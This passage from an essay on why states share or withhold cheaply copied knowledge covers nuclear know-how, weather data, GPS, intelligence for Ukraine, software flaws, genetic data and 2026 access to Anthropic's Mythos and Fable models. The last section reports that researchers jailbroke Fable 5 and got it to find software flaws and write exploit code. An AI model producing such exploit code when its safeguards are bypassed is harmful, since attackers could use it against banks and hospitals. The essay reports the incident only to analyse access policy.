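| 1960–1961 | The United States sees no need for a centrifuge plant | Largely open | West Germany and the Netherlands classify new work |
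| 2011 onwards | A world market supplies reactor fuel | Largely open | Suppliers avoid sales that would let the buyer copy a plant |

Reactor knowledge fits this idea, since governments released it as supply grew. But they also had other reasons to release it in the mid-1950s, including other countries' progress and competition for influence.

The United States asked its allies to keep enrichment knowledge secret even though it was not short of enriched uranium. A 1960 Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paper gives three reasons why the country had done so little work on centrifuges: no foreseeable production need, high expected costs and tight budgets. In the same year John McCone, the AEC's chairman, suggested saturating the market with cheap American reactor fuel to discourage others from making their own. American officials were thus considering selling more fuel, a rival good, while asking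 their allies to hide non-rival knowledge.

The controls continued even when enriched uranium became plentiful. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme into fuel for American power plants. During those years, the suppliers made their rules on enrichment more specific and still aimed to prevent buyers from copying an enrichment plant.

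Abundant uranium may even have made it easier for suppliers to refuse to share nuclear knowledge. When a supplier can offer a country all the fuel it needs, the country has a weaker argument for wanting its own enrichment plant. It may also have less to bargain with. In the early 1950s, countries with uranium ore could exchange it for some American knowledge, but a buyer with enough ore has little reason to make that trade.

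## Was nuclear know-how withheld for advantage or because it was dangerous?

Governments guarded enrichment technology even when uranium was plentiful, so shortage can't have been their main reason. But that doesn't mean they wanted an advantage over rivals. They may have thought that each additional country with the bomb made nuclear war more likely. They may have wanted to protect their companies' sales of reactors and fuel. Or they may have found the knowledge too expensive to teach, because much of it was tacit.

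These reasons predict different choices about whom to refuse.

| Reason for withholding | Who should be refused | Who should get help |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over rivals | Rivals, and friends who might leak to them | Trusted allies, especially against a shared enemy |
| Danger from more nuclear states | Every country without the bomb, friendly or not | Countries that already have it |
| Commercial advantage | Countries that could become competing sellers | Customers who will have to keep buying |
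| Cost of teaching tacit knowledge | Countries with few trained engineers | Countries that need little teaching; anyone could have the documents |

In the sharing rule, the cost of teaching is part of c, the cost of supply. The other three reasons raise k, the holder's loss as a share of the recipient's benefit.

A country might refuse to share nuclear know-how with an enemy that lacks the bomb either to keep its advantage or because the knowledge is dangerous. The United States would have kept centrifuge designs from China in 1960 for either reason. How a country treats a friend without the bomb, such as Britain in 1946, is a better test of its motive.

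### Britain in 1946 and 1958

The 1946 Act cut Britain off from technology its scientists had helped to develop, but in 1958 Congress allowed Britain to receive American weapon designs. The danger of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries explains the timing well. In 1946, American help would have created a second nuclear state sooner. By 1958 Britain already had its own bombs, so sharing better designs with it would not create another nuclear state. The 1958 law also required a recipient to have made "substantial progress" on weapons, which fits a wish to avoid creating new nuclear states.

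Advantage over the Soviet Union explains the decision to share with Britain in 1958 just as well. The Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and a better-armed Britain would help to deter them. It explains the 1946 Act less well, unless Congress feared leaks, which it had some reason to do. In March 1946, five months before the Act became law, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets from the wartime project in Canada to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, confessed to spying in January 1950, and talks on closer cooperation collapsed soon afterwards. But the United States shared other military secrets with Britain almost without restriction, so fear of spies is probably only part of the reason.

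Congress also didn't know that President Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed, in 1943 and 1944, to work together on the bomb and to continue after the war. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill later that there would have been no such Act if he had known. That secrecy may explain why Britain got no exception in 1946, but not why the ban on sharing weapon designs lasted another twelve years. When leading members of Congress learned of the agreements in 1947, they were angry that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and they didn't reopen the exchange of designs.

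The other two reasons don't explain the British case well. Some American officials suspected during the war that Britain wanted the research for its post-war industry, but this could justify secrecy about reactors, not about bombs, which had no commercial market. Britain would also have been one of the easiest countries to teach, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

America's treatment of France is harder to explain by danger alone. France tested a bomb in 1960, so helping it would no longer have created a new nuclear state, but the United States began secretly advising its weapons programme only in the 1970s. American officials distrusted French security, and one test may not have counted as "substantial progress". Danger seems to explain why an ally needed a bomb before it could get help, and advantage over the Soviet Union helps to explain which nuclear ally got help first.

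### Which governments helped others towards a bomb?

For *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) collected data on "sensitive" nuclear assistance from 1951 to 2000. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* describes this assistance as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities to make it. Kroenig tested whether military power, shared enemies, dependence on a superpower and economic motives predicted which countries helped which.

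Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) summarises the results. A government was less likely to help a country much weaker than itself, and more likely to help one with which it shared an enemy. Governments vulnerable to pressure from a superpower helped less, and so did members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Economic motives seemed to matter little. France's help to Israel between 1959 and 1965 fits the pattern, since both saw Egypt as an enemy, and Egypt was backing the rebels in French Algeria.

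Kroenig (2010), in a talk also called *Exporting the Bomb*, explained why power matters. A country that could invade its neighbour loses that option when the neighbour gets the bomb, and its threats become less believable. A country too weak to invade anyone doesn't face this loss, and may even gain if the bomb restrains a stronger rival.

If Kroenig is right, the spread of nuclear weapons threatens some countries more than others. The United States can send troops almost anywhere, so it loses some freedom of action whenever another country gets the bomb. Even a friendly country depends less on American protection once it has its own weapons. The United States would therefore refuse to help nearly the same countries whether it feared nuclear war or wanted to keep its power, so we can't infer its motive from its refusals. We can learn more from weaker suppliers, because some of them helped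 when a rival would bear most of the danger. If they had feared the spread of the bomb everywhere, they would have refused everyone.

These results have weaknesses. Sensitive transfers are rare and usually secret, so a few missed cases could change the estimates. National economic figures can fail to reflect a company's or a ministry's wish for one big contract. Governments with no intention of making such transfers may have been the most willing to join the NPT, in which case the treaty itself may have changed little.

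### Who got civilian nuclear help?

Countries share civilian nuclear technology much more often. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He argued that suppliers use such agreements to strengthen their allies and constrain their enemies, but found very little support for the idea that suppliers follow rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

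Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), tests the same ideas. Each of its roughly 141,000 observations pairs a possible supplier with a possible recipient in a single year. A logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how each factor changes the chance that the pair signs an agreement that year, with the other factors held at their averages.

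| Factor | Agreements per 10,000 observations without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries are military allies | 34 | 67 |
| They are in a military conflict with each other | 36 | 13 |
| They share an enemy | 35 | 42 |
| The recipient is an enemy of a superpower | 34 | 52 |
| The recipient is pursuing nuclear weapons | 34 | 52 |
| The recipient belongs to the NPT | 40 | 32 |

Allies were about twice as likely as other pairs to sign an agreement, and countries in conflict were about a third as likely as those at peace. This is good evidence that suppliers withheld know-how to keep an advantage over rivals. Countries that were trying to build a bomb also got more agreements, when they should have got fewer if suppliers had mainly feared its spread. But these countries may have asked more often, and Fuhrmann thinks some probably hid their aims from suppliers.

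The United States put its alliance with Iran first when it supplied nuclear help. Under a 1957 agreement, it gave Iran a research reactor and 5.5 kilograms of enriched uranium, and in 1974 it agreed to supply fuel for eight power reactors. Fuhrmann found that American leaders wanted to strengthen the alliance and protect Iran from Soviet pressure, and that concern about weapons had little effect at the highest levels. The cooperation ended in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Iran never received the power reactors, but it kept the research reactor and the knowledge it had gained.

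Some of the estimates are less stable. Between 1992 and 2000, allies were slightly less likely than other pairs to sign an agreement, and the link with weapons programmes was no longer statistically clear. When Fuhrmann counted an agreement as active for 15 years instead of only in the year of signing, the estimate for NPT members changed from negative to positive, although he calls the results "virtually identical". So it is unclear whether suppliers rewarded countries for joining the treaty.

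Fuhrmann's results are also more compatible with a commercial motive than Kroenig's. As a recipient's existing nuclear resources rose from somewhat below average to somewhat above, its chance of an agreement rose from 9 to 48 in 10,000, the largest effect in the model. A company looking for customers would choose countries with more resources. But those countries would also need less teaching, so the result is also consistent with tacit knowledge being hard to transfer.

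### Could a country learn to build a bomb from documents?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that building the bomb depends heavily on unwritten skills. In their view, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in a limited sense, because if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the technology even if it had the documents.

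The first bomb was harder to design than its inventors expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggested that a later team could do the design work with far fewer people. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb using only public sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. They had to communicate with their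 supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler uranium one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. A machine shop could apparently have made the parts from their report. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the one at Hiroshima.

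This is strong evidence that a written design was no longer out of reach, but weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, because nobody built the bomb. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out that a country would also have to produce the fissile material, cast the explosives and assemble the device without killing its own workers. The experiment's planners estimated that the reactor and plants for 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. The three saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one.

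A country with the documents might still fail because it lacks tacit knowledge. But if documents were useless without training, the United States would have had little reason to keep them secret and threaten people with 20 years in prison for passing them on. Dobson and Selden worked only from public sources, but under the "born classified" rule their design was secret from the moment they created it, and officials still black out most of their report. The government apparently thinks that even a paper design would save another country some work.

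### Did withholding know-how work?

Most countries have never built a bomb, but this is only weak evidence that secrecy worked. If Kemp is right that nearly every state could now build a simple centrifuge, many countries without the bomb have chosen not to build it, and secrecy deserves less credit than it usually gets.

Two statistical studies suggest that outside help still matters. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that countries were more likely to produce nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive nuclear help or had strong industries of their own. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes weapons more likely to spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) disputes Fuhrmann's finding, arguing that civilian programmes seldom lead to weapons.

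These studies probably overstate the effect of foreign help, because countries that want a bomb look for help. Fuhrmann's own estimates show that countries with weapons programmes get more civilian nuclear agreements. But Kemp's conclusion doesn't mean help is useless, since a country that could build a centrifuge alone may still save years by seeing someone else's. So withholding know-how seems mostly to have delayed weapons programmes.

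### How much of this applies to AI advice?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often mention the same differences between the two technologies: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is software that inspectors can't easily count, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree on its risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

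The breadth of AI's uses matters most for predicting whether countries will share AI advice. People ask AI about crops, contracts and school lessons, and a government that withheld those answers would gain almost no military advantage and prevent almost no danger. Even with nuclear technology, countries signed thousands of civilian agreements, while sensitive help stayed rare. The nuclear record therefore gives little reason to expect secrecy about most AI answers. It is a better guide to how countries will treat answers about weapons or unfixed software flaws, and the methods for building the AI itself, which, like enrichment technology, let a country do without its supplier.

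An AI provider may also find it easier than a nuclear supplier to separate peaceful uses from military ones. A power reactor makes plutonium as well as electricity, but an AI advisor can answer one question and refuse the next. The provider still has to decide which questions to refuse. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. AI providers face similar disputes, because a vaccine maker and a weapon maker may both ask how a virus infects cells.

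The need for tacit knowledge may protect military secrets less well once AI can teach. Livermore's managers kept their experts away from the young physicists because even an expert's surprised look could help them. Unlike a document, an AI advisor can respond to a reader's mistakes, answer follow-up questions and suggest why a test failed. It can't supply plutonium or years of hands-on practice, but it might pass on some of what used to require a visiting expert. That would give its owner more reason to make it refuse questions about weapons.

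Commercial motives may matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Kroenig found that economics played little part, but he was studying governments, which controlled the sensitive technology. Private companies own the strongest AI models, and they may have commercial reasons to withhold model weights and training methods even from a country that no government regards as a threat, just as Moderna withheld its vaccine recipe.

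## When have states shared information that costs nothing to copy?

Nuclear know-how is dangerous and some of it is hard to teach, so governments had several reasons to withhold it that were unrelated to the cost of copying. Weather readings, satellite signals and air raid warnings are a better test, because a government that already has them can supply one more user for almost nothing, and the user needs little training. Governments have shared some of this information, withheld some, and sometimes changed their minds about the same information.

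### Weather data in peace and war

A storm that reaches France on Thursday may have been off the coast of Canada on Monday, so every weather service needs other countries' readings and has its own to offer in return. In peacetime, a neighbour's better forecast does a country almost no harm. In the sharing rule, g is therefore large and k is close to zero.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency with 193 member states and territories, coordinates the exchange of weather data. The WMO says "free and unrestricted exchange of data" has been its bedrock since its founding more than 70 years ago. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather readings even though they kept their uranium enrichment methods from each other. From the 1960s, Washington and Moscow both hosted world centres of the WMO's forecasting network.

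In October 2021, the WMO (2021) approved a single policy for weather, climate, ocean and related data. *The new WMO Unified Data Policy*, from the Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), explains that the policy has two tiers: members "shall" exchange "core" data but don't have to exchange the rest. The two tiers go back to 1995, when some European weather services were selling data and didn't want private forecasters to get all of it free and compete with them.

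In both world wars, governments stopped exchanging weather reports. Norway was neutral in the First World War but lost the reports it had been getting from Britain. Its meteorologists set up many more stations of their own and used the readings to work out the theory of weather fronts. In the Second World War, the combatants encrypted their reports because an enemy could use them to choose a night for a bombing raid. In October 1943, a German submarine crew secretly set up an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador to get readings that Germany would have received for free in peacetime.

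Secrecy also hurt the countries that practised it. A hurricane struck the Texas coast in July 1943 with little warning, partly because ships in the Gulf of Mexico were keeping radio silence to hide from submarines.

Sending a barometer reading cost no more in 1943 than in 1938, but by 1943 the recipient could use it to kill people, which raised k.

### Why the United States stopped degrading GPS

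The American GPS satellites broadcast time signals, and a receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. The satellites send the same signals however many receivers use them, so one more user costs the United States nothing.

Until May 2000, the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, a policy it called Selective Availability, while its armed forces could use an accurate signal. The government did extra work to withhold a signal it could have shared for free.

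With the errors, a civilian receiver was accurate to within 100 metres, which could put a driver on the wrong street. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) predicted that without them accuracy would improve to within 12 metres more than 95% of the time, and within 6 metres about half the time. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports a horizontal error of only 2.8 metres in the first hours after the change, but that figure comes from a single receiver, so it is weak evidence of the accuracy an ordinary user got.

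The government's page *Selective Availability* says that it had degraded the signal for national security and stopped in order to serve civil and commercial users better. Another official document, the *GPS SA Factsheet*, gives two further reasons why the change made sense:

- **The United States gained from other people's use.** GPS had become the world's standard for satellite navigation because the government gave away both the signal and the technical details for building receivers. American companies sold many of those receivers.
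- **The armed forces had found a narrower way to withhold it.** They had shown that they could degrade the signal in one region, without affecting users elsewhere.

The errors were also becoming less effective. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting these corrections to ships, cancelling errors that another part of the American government had added.

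The United States had switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal once before, during the Gulf War of 1990–91, because its troops had too few military receivers and were using civilian ones. The shortage of receivers led the government to improve a signal that one person can use without leaving less for others.

StrategyPage assumed that the United States would bring back the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals during a war. The government has since said that it has "no intent to ever use" these errors, known as Selective Availability, again, and in 2007 it decided to buy new satellites that can't produce them. But it hasn't given up the power to withhold GPS. The current version of *Selective Availability* says the military is developing ways to deny GPS to adversaries region by region. Europe and China have built their own satellite navigation systems, partly to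 avoid depending on an American signal.

GPS partly supports the advantage view, since the United States withheld a free good for military advantage. But it also weakens that view, because the United States shared the signal with everyone else once it could block an enemy's access without blocking everyone's.

### A week without American intelligence

In March 2025 the United States withheld intelligence from Ukraine, a country it was helping to defend. It had given Ukraine intelligence about Russian forces for three years, including warnings of attacks. On 5 March John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed that the United States had stopped sharing it.

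The pause lasted about a week. Okrainec (2025), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration*, dates its start to 3 March rather than 5 March. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same. In a joint statement, quoted in The Independent's *US ends pause on intelligence and security assistance to Ukraine*, the United States promised to "immediately lift the pause on intelligence sharing". Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, later confirmed that the pause had ended, according to Ukrinform's *US intel chief confirms end of pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine*.

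Ratcliffe said President Trump had doubted whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was committed to peace. Okrainec interprets the pause as an attempt to pressure Zelenskyy into accepting the ceasefire, which is hard to dispute given when the pause ended.

Cost can't explain the pause. Once American analysts have spotted a missile launch, they can warn Ukraine with a message. The recipient might leak the intelligence and expose a source, but nothing suggests that this risk rose sharply in the first week of March and fell again in the second. The United States also stopped and resumed sending weapons at the same time, even though weapons, unlike warnings, are expensive and can't be given away and kept.

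The United States was otherwise willing to give Ukraine warnings. It withheld them because Ukraine needed them badly, not because it feared what Ukraine would do with them. According to Just Security, Ukraine uses such warnings to turn on air defences, move equipment and send alerts to civilians' phones so that they can take shelter. It was unclear how much the pause covered, and the United States may have kept passing on some warnings of imminent strikes.

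The sharing rule misses this motive because it treats g, what the holder gets in return, as fixed. Suppose the holder loses 1 by sharing and gets 5 in return. It gains by sharing, but it may still refuse if it thinks that holding out for a week will raise the return to 20. A threat like this works best when the recipient has no other source. Soon afterwards, the Belfer Center (2025) asked the intelligence historian Calder Walton whether other countries could fill the gap if the United States stepped back again.

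The effect of the intelligence pause is harder to judge, because Ukraine was short of weapons as well as warnings and might have accepted the ceasefire proposal to get the weapons back.

### Software flaws that the government knows about

When an American agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer with little more than an email. The manufacturer can then fix the flaw for all its customers, and the agency can't limit the fix to the United States and its allies. The fix protects American hospitals and banks but also shuts American spies out of foreign computers.

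Under the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a software flaw unless there is a "demonstrable" and "overriding" interest in using it. For each flaw, a board with members from intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government could learn by exploiting it.

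The government has published very little about the results. In the year to September 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies had first submitted 29 of these that year. The other ten were cases from earlier years that the government reconsidered, so it had probably kept those flaws secret for a while.

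This count doesn't show what share of flaws the government disclosed, because the number under review is secret. If agencies submitted 30 new flaws that year, they disclosed 97% of them. If they submitted 300, they disclosed fewer than 10%. The law requires the director to give Congress the number submitted, but in a classified report, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Even that number would be incomplete, since some flaws never go to the board, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. ODNI also doesn't know how many of the 39 the manufacturers fixed.

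The NSA did once give a rate, saying in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. This was the agency's own figure, from before the 2017 policy, and it left out how long the NSA had used the flaws before disclosing them. A flaw used to break into computers for two years and then reported would still count as disclosed.

Keeping a software flaw secret is also risky for the state that holds it. The NSA kept one in Microsoft's Windows secret for several years, until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. A flaw is also less useful once others are likely to find it, which may happen sooner now that AI models can search for flaws.

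The government seems to share many flaws and keep some secret, although disclosing any of them takes about the same effort. Under the policy, officials are supposed to decide based on what the United States would gain or lose, and the effort of disclosure is barely a factor.

### Genetic data is free, and so far the payments are tiny

On 11 January 2020 a team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the genome of the new coronavirus online. Within two days, Moderna had used it to design a vaccine. Anyone could copy the genome, and thousands of laboratories did. Moderna didn't share its vaccine recipe with Afrigen, a South African company that set out to copy the vaccine.

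Scientists routinely put the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes into public databases. A company that wants a physical sample of a rare plant usually needs the consent of the country where the plant grows and must agree on compensation. If the company only needs the plant's sequence, it can download it, with "few rules in place around access", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

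The scarcity view predicts this free sharing, though governments often had little to do with it. The scientist who uploads a sequence gets a publication out of it, and many journals require the upload. The country of origin, rather than the scientist, loses any payment it might have asked for.

Governments tried to make up for this by separately agreeing to create the Cali Fund at a UN conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. Companies that profit from genetic data would pay into the fund, which would support conservation and the communities that protect nature. Large users "should" contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover, but this is not legally binding (Dwyer, 2025, in *Revealed*). A document prepared for the negotiators suggested that the industries concerned could provide $1 billion a year.

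The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. By the end of that year it had received one payment, $1,000 from a British company called TierraViva AI. After $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee, it held $997, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 it had received a total of $7,085 from three companies, with another $3,571 pledged, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). The amount received is about $7 for every million dollars the fund might have raised in a single year. When the next conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October, the fund was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

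A company has little reason to pay for data it can download anyway. If a seed company with a turnover of $500 million pays its 0.1%, it is $500,000 poorer and has the same data as a competitor that pays nothing. The policy researcher Juliette Landry told Agence France-Presse that companies may hold back for this reason, though she thought it too early to call the fund a failure. The biodiversity convention that runs the scheme appeals to companies' sense of responsibility in *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (CBD, 2026). No country has a law that encourages them to contribute.

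The drug industry's federation blames the fund's design. It says that the payments overlap with existing law and that the designers misunderstood how companies use genetic data to find drugs. To avoid paying twice, companies also want countries to recognise payments to the fund. These complaints are reasonable, but a company keen to pay could have sent more than a few thousand dollars while governments dealt with them.

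Even a full fund might not pay the countries people expect it to. Makowska Curran (2026) modelled different ways of dividing the money and found that a formula based on where the data came from would give nearly half to wealthy countries with large research sectors and 6.4% to African states.

### Can countries trade pathogen data for vaccines?

Governments are negotiating stronger terms for sharing pathogens. Under a planned annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies developed from them. In May 2026 the WHO's members gave themselves another year to finish the annex. After a further round of talks in November, they were still aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement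 PABS Annex* (2026).

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposed systems, one from the group of African states and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts with the WHO, which the Cali Fund lacks. They differ on where to keep the data, who may use it and on what terms, and when a company's obligation to share its products begins. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts because they wanted the terms settled in the annex, rather than negotiated later between the WHO and each manufacturer.

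An older scheme for influenza shows that a bargain like this is possible. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed that manufacturers receiving such samples would sign contracts to provide vaccines or other help in a pandemic. Indonesia had some bargaining power because it could withhold the physical samples.

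A sequence that is already online is much harder to withhold. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) argues that a country gains no reliable leverage by sharing its data only in return for a share of the vaccines. Other countries may share the same data without conditions, and a virus that has crossed a border can be sampled on the other side. Love also thinks that tracing a product back to one sequence may be impractical, and that restrictions would slow research in an emergency.

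Love proposes that governments impose the obligation when they approve a vaccine for sale. A manufacturer can get a sequence from many places, but it can't sell a vaccine in Germany without permission from European regulators. The weakness is that the most valuable markets belong to rich countries, which would have to use their power over manufacturers to help other countries, and they mostly chose not to do that during the COVID-19 pandemic.

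### What the cases have in common

The table sets the cases side by side. The last row is there for contrast, since money is rival.

| Case | Cost of one more user | What was at stake for the holder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather data in peacetime | Almost nothing | Other countries' readings in return; some income from selling data | Free exchange of core data, even between Cold War rivals |
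| Weather data in the world wars | Almost nothing | An enemy could plan attacks with it | Kept secret |
| Accurate civilian GPS before May 2000 | Nothing | An enemy could aim weapons with it | Withheld, except during the Gulf War |
| Accurate civilian GPS since May 2000 | Nothing | Little, because the military can deny the signal in one region | Open to everyone |
| Intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Almost nothing, once analysts have it | A concession from Ukraine | Withheld for about a week |
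| Software flaws known to the US government | Almost nothing | Access to foreign computers, against the safety of American ones | Some disclosed and some kept, in unknown proportions |
| Genetic sequence data | Almost nothing | Possible payments to the country of origin | Mostly open |
| Payments for using genetic data | A dollar for every dollar paid | Company profits | $7,085 by October 2026 |

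In the first seven rows, copying the information costs almost nothing, but the outcomes differ, so a low cost was not enough to make holders share. Weather and GPS are the most convincing cases because the policy changed while the information stayed the same. But other things changed in those cases too. The United States might have kept degrading GPS for longer if the Coast Guard's corrections hadn't already made the errors easy to avoid.

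The seven cases in the table can't show how often states share information that is easy to copy. They are well-known cases picked because they differ, and four concern only the United States. Governments probably also share a lot of routine information that gets little attention, such as tide tables and crop statistics, and keep secrets that outsiders have never heard of. Explaining secrecy by high stakes is also circular if the secrecy is the only evidence that the stakes were high. The wartime weather reports mostly avoid this problem, since anyone in 1939 could have seen why a bomber crew would want a forecast. But outsiders can't judge the stakes independently for the software flaws, because they don't know which ones the government kept secret.

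## Who was given the strongest AI models in 2026, and who was refused?

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government had to decide who could use AI models that find thousands of software flaws. They changed their minds several times within a few months, and those changes give some evidence of their reasons.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same ability to break into banks or hospitals, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably stop them.

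Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that could use it to repair important software. It named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and added more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic mostly gave misuse as its reason for limiting access, but it also wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It seems to have worried less about its own competitors, since Google got access despite building rival models.

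On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a software breach would do the most harm. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had limited time to fix their software.

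### Britain had access before the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, regularly examined Anthropic's models before release. The European Commission had no such access to Anthropic's Mythos model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the Commission had met the company four or five times by mid-May without getting the model. European banks were among the most worried, because Mythos could quickly expose flaws in the ageing software the finance sector still relies on, and top American banks already had access.

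The White House opposed wider access at the time, citing security and, reportedly, compute. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the company might want only the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity", while AISI had a record of good work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also a regulator. A regulator could use what it learns from a model as evidence against the company that shared it.

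OpenAI made the EU a better offer in May, when it began sharing its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses, and promised briefings from its engineers. This made Europe less dependent on Anthropic and gained OpenAI goodwill in a large market. In early June Anthropic also offered the EU access to Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the EU lost that access within days.

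### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about computer security. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for "any foreign national". The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

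The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic obeyed but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that companies could hardly release new models if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

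Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same code as Fable 5, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back. But if the results are right, losing access to Fable 5 would have made very little difference to an attacker.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, David Sacks, giving the government's side, said the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less than cooperative about fixing the jailbreak. In his view, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

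The administration was also feuding with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and President Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke" (The National, 2026). This hostility may have made the order harsher, but it can't explain all of the year's restrictions, because the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

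### How access came back

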